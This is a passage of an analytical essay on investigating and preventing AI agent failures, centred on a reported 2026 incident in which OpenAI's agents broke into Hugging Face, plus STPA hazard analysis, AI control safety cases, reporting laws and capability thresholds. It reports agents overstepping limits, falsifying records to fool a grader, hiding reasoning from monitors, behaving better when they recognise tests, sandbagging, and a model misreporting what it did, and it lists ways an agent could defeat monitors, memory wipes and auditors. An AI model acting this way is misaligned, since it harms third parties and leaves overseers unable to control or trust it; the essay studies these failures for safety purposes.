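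If the repairs were merely incomplete, each new round of attacks should find fewer flaws, but if removing causes has reached its limit, flaws should keep turning up at a similar rate. OpenAI could estimate how many remain by comparing lists from two independent teams, as with Shebl's hospital teams. Suppose each team finds 20 flaws. If 15 are on both lists, there are about 27 flaws in total, and the teams have missed about two. If only two are on both lists, there are about 200, and the teams have missed about 160.

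One sequence of failures isn't enough to show which of the two explanations is right, particularly since the models and the environment changed between July and September. The later incident was also much less serious. Detection may have improved, even though prevention failed again. In July, OpenAI didn't discover that its own agents were involved until a week after the last intrusion at Hugging Face, but in September it began its pause on the day of the incident.

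Better detection also makes a safety record look worse. Since July, OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. That number depends on how thoroughly the company searches for such activity as well as on how often it occurs. Similarly, incident reports on a hospital ward can rise while harm falls.

### Running a failure again

An AI developer can often restart a model from the same point, remove the suspected cause of a failure and see what the model does. This experiment can refute a claim about the cause, which nobody could test in the case of Flach's surgeon.

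OpenAI built a test that measures how often a model attacks computer systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall to less than 1% of its original level when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its products. This suggests that the test's set-up contributed a great deal to the behaviour. But OpenAI changed the instructions and the software together, and would have to change them one at a time to find out which of them mattered.

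A model's behaviour also varies between identical runs. Suppose an agent breaks the rules in one run out of ten. Investigators remove the suspected cause and see ten clean runs. Even if that cause had no effect, there would be a 35% chance of this result, and they would need 29 clean runs to bring the chance below 5%. By the 3/*n* rule, rarer behaviour would take many more runs.

The July attack would be much harder to repeat than a single run, because one agent's message changed what hundreds of others did. To test whether the message board was necessary, investigators would have to restart the whole population of agents several times with the board and several times without it. Wijk and colleagues spent about $400,000 in free computing credits on an analysis that consisted mostly of reading old transcripts. They could not question the main model because OpenAI had encrypted it and put it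 out of use, a sensible precaution that also prevented outsiders from testing the causes.

Investigators can read a model's reasoning more easily than a surgeon's, but they can't assume that the written reasons are the real ones. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) points to research on this problem at Anthropic, another AI developer. In one study, Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) added hints about the answer to questions. When a hint changed the answer given by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time. The agents in July often wrote that they were cheating, which is good evidence that they recognised it. If they didn't mention some other motive, that would be much weaker evidence that they didn't have it.

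A confirmed cause of one model's failure may also not apply to the next model. On 19 July, copies of a different research model regained control of OpenAI's shared server using material that earlier agents had left there. An explanation based only on the first model's training would not have covered this danger, because any capable model that found the material could have used it.

### Does correction carry over?

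Developers often respond to a failure by training the model not to repeat it. Hospitals class staff training as a weak safety measure, partly because staff forget, leave or get tired. A correction to a model reaches every copy at once and doesn't weaken under a heavy workload. But the model may learn to avoid the examples it has seen without learning the rule behind them.

Studies from 2025 found that the effects of training can partly carry over to new situations. Bronson Schoen and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained models to follow written principles against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from users, and then tested the models in situations that differed from the training. OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions in 13% of cases before the training and 0.4% afterwards. However, the models often recognised that they were being tested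 and behaved better when they did, so part of the improvement may disappear in real use.

Even a 0.4% rate of misbehavior can be dangerous when there are many agents. About 40 out of 10,000 agents would misbehave, and in July one agent's message was enough to start the main board.

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a clearer case of safety training failing to transfer. They trained a model on programming tasks that it could cheat on. It learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in other ways, including sabotage. Standard safety training, based on conversations, made it behave well in conversations but not when it worked as an agent. More varied safety training helped, and so did preventing the cheating.

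Correcting a failure can also hide it. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI study by Bowen Baker and colleagues (2025), who penalised a model whenever its reasoning showed an intention to cheat. Under strong penalties, models can learn to hide the intention and keep cheating. A developer who looked only at the reasoning would think the correction had worked.

The evidence from 2026 is less direct. OpenAI says it has fixed the vast majority of the cheating methods it has observed, yet cheating increased during the training runs behind the July incident. GPT-5.6 Sol had completed OpenAI's pre-release training, but its copies, running without the usual safeguards, made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI has not published how many copies of each model it launched, so outsiders can't tell whether Sol was less likely than the other models to join. Neither the increase in cheating nor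 Sol's part in the attack shows how a model behaves after training on the July failures.

OpenAI now plans to train its models on more examples of unauthorised access and of dealing with other agents. It could leave some known failures out of the training and test the models on them afterwards, to see whether the training helps with failures it did not include. This would still test only for failures that someone had already seen.

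The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's wider proposal for outside investigators to ask which training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would reliably address its causes. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

### Who has to report, and who can investigate?

Developers' duties to report failures differ between the European Union, California and New York. The table shows the position in December 2026.

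| Law | What a developer must report | Deadline | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act, high-risk systems** | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of fundamental-rights law | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | Little practical effect yet |
| **EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models** | Serious incidents and possible corrective measures | Without undue delay | Since August 2025 |
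| **California, SB 53** | "Critical safety incidents" involving the most advanced models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Since January 2026 |
| **New York, RAISE Act** | The same incidents as in California | 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |

The EU's main duties for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027 and August 2028 because the Digital Omnibus law postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in July 2026. New York's law will take effect within weeks, according to Mondaq's April 2026 summary, but nobody has to report under it yet.

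These laws would miss many useful warnings. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the EU's definition of a serious incident mainly covers harm that has happened and doesn't include near misses. California's definition covers a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the break-in at Hugging Face would not qualify on that ground. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agents did falsify records, but it is debatable whether that counts, because as far as Wijk and colleagues could see, they wanted to fool an automatic marker, not people.

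None of the three places has an agency that routinely investigates serious AI failures to find their causes, as the NTSB does for American air accidents. The European Commission comes closest. Since August 2026 it has been able to use its powers to demand documents about a general-purpose model and to evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. In California, developers report to the state's emergency services office and the attorney general can take them to court, but establishing whether a company broke the law doesn't necessarily explain why its model failed.

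METR and Redwood Research investigated the July attack at OpenAI's invitation. They took no payment apart from the computing credits, and they praise the company's openness. The two sides agreed on the questions in advance, but OpenAI set the dates and could remove any non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues say no important deletions went unexplained. They admit that fear of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

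A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* blamed OpenAI for these terms and called for the access and editorial independence the NTSB has. After the Washington collision, the NTSB didn't need the FAA's permission to publish that the FAA had no record of reviewing the helicopter route.

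## Can an AI system be shown safe before it fails?

METR and Redwood Research could study OpenAI's agents only after the agents had broken into another company. Ten months before the break-in, Mylius tried to work out in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) how the safeguards around such an agent might fail.

### An agent that may not be on your side

Mylius analysed a hypothetical AI company that lets an agent run experiments on secret code. The agent can edit files and browse the web, and nobody knows whether to trust it. The scenario comes from *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (2025) by Tomek Korbak and colleagues. "AI control" means using safeguards that should work even if the model tries to get round them.

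Following STPA, Mylius first diagrammed who controls what. A user gives the agent a task. A software layer passes the agent's work to two monitors: a weaker model that the company trusts and a second copy of the agent. Suspicious work goes to a human auditor. The software also wipes the agent's memory, and a team of developers can shut everything down.

Mylius examined one of the 18 hazards on the company's list of threats, the agent sending secret data to outsiders. He asked STPA's four questions about each command and then explored four unsafe commands in detail.

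| Safeguard | How it fails | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Developers shut the agent down** | They wait too long after it tries to steal code | Managers want the research finished, and security staff can't overrule them |
| **Software wipes the agent's memory** | The agent still remembers earlier tasks | The wipe has a bug, and nothing checks that it worked |
| **An auditor inspects suspicious work** | The auditor approves malicious code | The agent has persuaded the auditor, who reads its messages and never swaps with a colleague |
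| **Code review limits access to files** | The agent leaves itself notes in files it may edit | Reviewers don't notice a pattern of small changes |

Two of these scenarios resemble events in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents left one another messages on a shared server and staff on call let a test continue. But a long list of scenarios will nearly always include one that resembles the next accident. Mylius's diagram also has only one working agent, whereas hundreds joined the attack in July.

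Mylius concludes that STPA finds causes that a less structured review "may" miss. But he had no second team for comparison, and Korbak and colleagues never meant their sketch to be complete, so its gaps don't show that an ordinary review would have missed the same things. He also accepts that another systematic method might have found them. The best evidence he cites from a real company is a pilot at Google, where two engineers worked part-time for five months and found several defects. Finding these defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents, according to people who already knew the incidents had happened.

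Shalaleh Rismani, Roel Dobbe and AJung Moon had earlier tried STPA on three kinds of machine learning, from simple linear regression to a generative model, in *From Silos to Systems* (2024). They found that its main steps carried over with small changes. Mylius added the possibility that the system under control works against its controllers, for example by trying to win them over, which a device like an infusion pump doesn't do.

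### Good scores and bad systems

Most safety work on AI tests or improves the model. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, argue that such work can't show that a system is safe, because harm also depends on the people and organisations around the model. AUC is a common score for how well a model tells two groups apart, such as patients who will and won't need intensive care.

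One example is a model that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help. Its developers used past healthcare costs as a measure of how ill people were. Black patients had spent less than white patients with the same illnesses, so the model underestimated their needs. A model that predicted costs more accurately would have scored better but still underestimated those needs.

Kroll and colleagues think AI developers neglect two lessons from older industries. The first is to treat an organisation's habits as hazards, including constant rushing, reluctance to hear bad news, and completing safety paperwork for its own sake. The second is to remove a hazard by design wherever possible, so that nobody has to keep controlling it. For example, training a model on machines with no internet connection removes a hazard that monitoring its internet traffic would only control. The difference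 can be smaller in practice, though. In September, an OpenAI model got out through a configuration error in a network that should have been closed.

Some writers draw lessons from disasters such as the loss of *Challenger* and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and say that people knew of the risks beforehand. That is true of many disasters, but hindsight makes the known risks stand out, and many rushed, optimistic companies never have a disaster.

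Some people inside OpenAI now make the same complaint. David Robinson, who led the writing of its safety reports for 12 launches, resigned and published an essay about it on 3 October 2026. According to The News' *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, he blames the industry's culture more than any missing rule and wants AI companies to run like nuclear plants, with backups for human error. He writes that the companies "aren't being nearly careful enough", in a passage quoted in thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*.

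Around the same time, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Korbak, Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its work on safety cases, and Mikita Balesni. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they say that their former colleagues are now afraid to raise concerns and work with outside experts as they used to. They have an obvious interest in the dispute, but if they are right, OpenAI has made it harder for people to tell managers when a safety argument is wrong.

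### One claim, taken apart

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers use safety cases to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. For Mylius's imaginary company, one claim could be "this agent will not get our secret code out of the company". The table breaks this claim into three parts.

| Argument | Evidence | What would undermine it |
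|---|---|---|
| **The agent can reach the outside world only through its browser** | Specialists look for other ways out and find none | They missed one |
| **The monitors catch attempts to send code through the browser** | A team of testers tries 300 times, and the monitors catch every attempt | The agent is better at hiding code than the testers |
| **Developers stop the agent at the first alarm** | They do so in every drill | In real work, a deadline is at stake |

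All three parts have to hold. By the 3/*n* rule, 300 caught attempts show only that the monitors probably miss fewer than one in 100. The chance that code gets out is then at most about 1% if developers stop the agent the first time the monitors catch it, but could be as high as 50% if they let it carry on and it tries 70 times. The company would therefore gain more from making sure that someone stops the agent than from running another 300 tests.

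Mylius suggests building the whole safety case from an STPA. The company claims that it has prevented each loss, then breaks that claim down into hazards, unsafe commands and scenarios until it has evidence that something prevents each scenario. If an incident later disproves an assumption, the company can see which claims depended on it. This helps keep the safety case up to date, though the case will still omit any scenario that nobody thought of.

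### Safety cases for training

OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) that developers should not continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model without structured safety documents. Ideally these would be full safety cases, which it called an "aspirational north star". Safety cases usually concern whether to deploy a system, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). OpenAI extended the idea to training because its agents' behaviour in July had shown that a model can do harm before release.

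The training team has to make a case for its alignment training, sandboxes and monitoring. As 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, someone from another team then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. Each senior leader who reviews the case has a veto. Training stops automatically if nobody responds in time to a high-priority alarm.

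The dissenting report addresses one of the main faults of the Nimrod safety case, whose writers assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. But the dissenter works for the same company, and so do the leaders with a veto. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would also give vetoes to the board and technical staff. He worries about safety cases that work by listing risks, and wants attempted misbehavior to count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. He thinks the guidelines would be a great improvement if OpenAI followed them fully, but would not be enough for a sufficiently advanced AI.

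According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model. By November, OpenAI was describing a wider process in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which says that the company has introduced safety cases and that a model needs a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and another before release.

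Outsiders may soon be able to check parts of the argument. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes Apollo's plan to put six people inside the company for four months to test four claims:

- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
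- Strong tests do not provoke such subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

An outsider could find these claims to be false, which makes them more useful than a general statement that a model is safe. Apollo will publish its methods and conclusions, and OpenAI may not remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. But OpenAI may remove confidential evidence, and Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

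### Thresholds set in advance

A capability threshold is a rule, set in advance, that a developer must put certain safeguards in place before going further if tests show that a model has a certain dangerous ability. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels. A model with *High* capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model with *Critical* capability could open up new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. Other leading developers have similar policies, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that these include conditions for halting work when safeguards aren't good enough.

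This is close to Flach's safety management, because decision makers know from the rule where the limit is before they reach it. OpenAI had to apply the rule in August 2026, when it found that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI imposed its strictest controls on Astra and that much of the work on the model had to wait for more secure systems. OpenAI acted without proof that Astra had reached the Critical level, but the Hugging Face attack had happened only weeks before, so it is hard to tell how much of this caution came from the threshold and how much from the attack.

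Showing that a model can't do something dangerous is much harder than showing that it can, because a model that fails at a task in testing may have had too little time or the wrong tools. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, adds that developers had not rigorously justified the numbers in their thresholds, and that several models together could cause a catastrophe. She was writing mainly about the first version of Anthropic's framework, but her point about several models fits the July attack well.

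The July attack also began during the kind of test that thresholds depend on. A rule about what must happen before release would not have applied to most of the agents involved, because they ran on a model that OpenAI never planned to release. Testing for a dangerous ability can require creating the conditions in which a model could use it, so the test itself needs a hazard analysis.

Companies can also change their thresholds. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework* reports that OpenAI is rewriting its framework as its models approach or cross the old thresholds. The 2025 version already allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it is applying tougher safeguards than before, which may well be true. Still, outsiders should compare each new version with the first as well as the previous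 one, just as someone should have compared Alaska Airlines' greasing intervals with the original 300 hours.

Shared thresholds would reduce the temptation to relax the rules to keep up. OpenAI has proposed some, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary published on 1 December. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate at each new level of ability, starting with how well people can monitor the model. They would judge the level partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity could help show that one model is more advanced than another, but not what the more advanced model would do with its abilities. The proposal leaves open where the first threshold should be and how a developer would pass the check.

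### The release that OpenAI cancelled

In September 2026 OpenAI scrapped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave the reasons in a Wall Street Journal interview that thezvi quotes. She said the model was less honest with users than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more inclined to continue without permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

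Testing revealed the problem before any customer encountered it, and OpenAI gave up a release as a result. Foresight worked as intended in this case, which shows that a developer under heavy competition will sometimes act on a bad test result.

A release cancelled after safety tests doesn't show that the model would have caused serious harm, because nobody will see what would have happened. It also doesn't show that the tests are good at catching dangerous models, because the public would eventually see a cancelled release whether the tests caught nine bad models in ten or only one. The models that passed would be better evidence, but people can learn whether those are safe only by using them.

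The decision to cancel was also easier than some later ones may be. A model that lies about its work and oversteps its instructions is a bad product, and Altman described the cancellation as a normal part of business. OpenAI had the previous model to compare it with, and could hope to fix the fault with further training. A model that customers love and whose danger is uncertain would be a harder test of the system.

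Researchers can plant faults in a model to measure how often testers miss them. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth team failed; it could question the model but couldn't examine its internal workings or training data. Four teams and one model are far too few to give a detection rate, but a developer could repeat the exercise with many planted faults, including some of the kinds that led to the GPT-6.1 decision.

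### What engineers could take for granted

Engineers developed hazard analysis for pumps, aircraft and reactors. They could usually assume that they knew which parts controlled which, that the parts would behave much the same from month to month, and that a good test resembled real use. All three assumptions are less reliable for AI agents.

When the July agents built their message board, they added a connection that was on nobody's diagram. Defenders of STPA can reply that people do this too, as when nurses invent workarounds, and that an analyst is supposed to draw the system as it really works and update the drawing. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models try to escape, or to contact agents they should be isolated from. These tests can reveal connections missing from the diagram, but they can't show that none remain.

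The second assumption fails with each new round of training. GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest than the model before it, though its makers presumably wanted the opposite. OpenAI planned to release it only about a month after GPT-6 Astra. A safety case for one version may therefore provide little evidence about the next. In one respect AI is easier to test than older technologies, because a model that nobody retrains doesn't wear out like the nut in an aircraft's tail, and testers can run the same copy thousands of times. Mylius thinks that a safety case built from STPA would be quicker to update, and that AI models could do part of the work. But if they did, the company would depend on one model's judgement to show that another is safe.

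The third problem is the most serious, because more testing doesn't solve it. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real tasks, but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises nine tests in ten. Testers will measure a rate of 1%. Running a hundred times as many tests would make their estimate more precise, but it would still be about a tenth of the real rate.

In one of OpenAI's safety tests, misaligned outcomes fell from 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.4% for GPT-6 Astra. But according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor. During tests of its ability to evade oversight, Astra began to recognise that it was being watched and changed its explanations. Some of the improvement could be real and some could be better behaviour under observation, but we can't tell how much of each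 from the two percentages.

Models also make the opposite mistake. Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* describes an Anthropic model that hacked a real company's systems because it mistook reality for a simulation. Training models to ignore the difference between tests and reality might help with both mistakes, if developers could do it reliably.

Engineers have met this problem before. In 2015 American regulators announced that software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised laboratory emissions tests and fully reduced pollution only during them. Researchers had found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road. AI developers can similarly check how models behave in ordinary internal use, which Apollo will examine among other things. Under OpenAI's guidelines, developers should also track whether models recognise tests and set a level at which training must stop.

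Supporters of AI control also reply that they don't need to trust the model's good behaviour in a test, because people or other models can act as attackers and try to beat the safeguards. This makes the argument much stronger, but the attackers have to be at least as capable as the real model. If the model hides what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging, the company may choose attackers who are too weak. OpenAI's 2025 framework listed sandbagging among the risks for which it was still developing tests.

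### Detecting failures and absorbing them

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, would put less effort into prediction. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect it to change society over decades because people and institutions adopt new tools slowly. They think nobody has a sound basis for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe, so governments shouldn't build policy on such estimates. They mainly recommend resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage when something goes wrong.

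Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model often can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Someone who asks for a persuasive email may be a marketer or a fraudster, and the text could be much the same. An email filter has a better chance of stopping the fraud, and it works whether a person or an AI wrote the message. This is partly why they favour spending on such defences, along with incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. They also want safeguards based on foresight, such as monitoring and limits on what an AI system can access.

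OpenAI's recent record gives this view some support. Prevention failed again in September, but Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. In a replay of the July attack, whose details OpenAI already knew, the new monitors raised the alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped. OpenAI has since built a "control room" that can halt a model's further output within 35 seconds of an order.

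A company with these tools can survive many mistakes that its hazard analysis missed, but somebody had to foresee the need for the tools. Mistakes are also harder to detect if models conceal what they are doing. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* cites an Axios report, based on unnamed sources, that some unreleased models have shown signs of hiding their reasoning or giving misleading explanations that satisfy the people monitoring them.

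Critics also doubt that AI will spread slowly enough for society to adapt. *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), by Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, points to how quickly professionals took up chatbots. The July attack suggests that even slow adoption by hospitals and banks would not protect them from a model that can reach other people's computers while still inside its developer's research environment.

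The most important disagreement is about failures too large to recover from. Resilience suits fraud, bad advice and most hacking, where there are many small failures and people can learn from each one. It is much less useful when there is no second chance. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that such scenarios are speculative, and that trying to prevent them by restricting AI to a few companies could make society more fragile. But if they are wrong about the probability, society can't discover this by trial and error.

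Even smaller failures do damage that someone has to bear. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) quotes Nick Reese, a former official at the US Department of Homeland Security, as saying that people don't tolerate airline crashes but "do tolerate significant AI failures". In July the damage fell on Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. On his blog, thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the security researcher Sean Heelan, who says a company should train such models only if it can guarantee that they won't interfere with anyone else. Mowshowitz would accept some interference if the damage were limited and the developer paid for it. To apply his rule, the developer would need a hazard analysis before the training run to establish how bad the damage could get.
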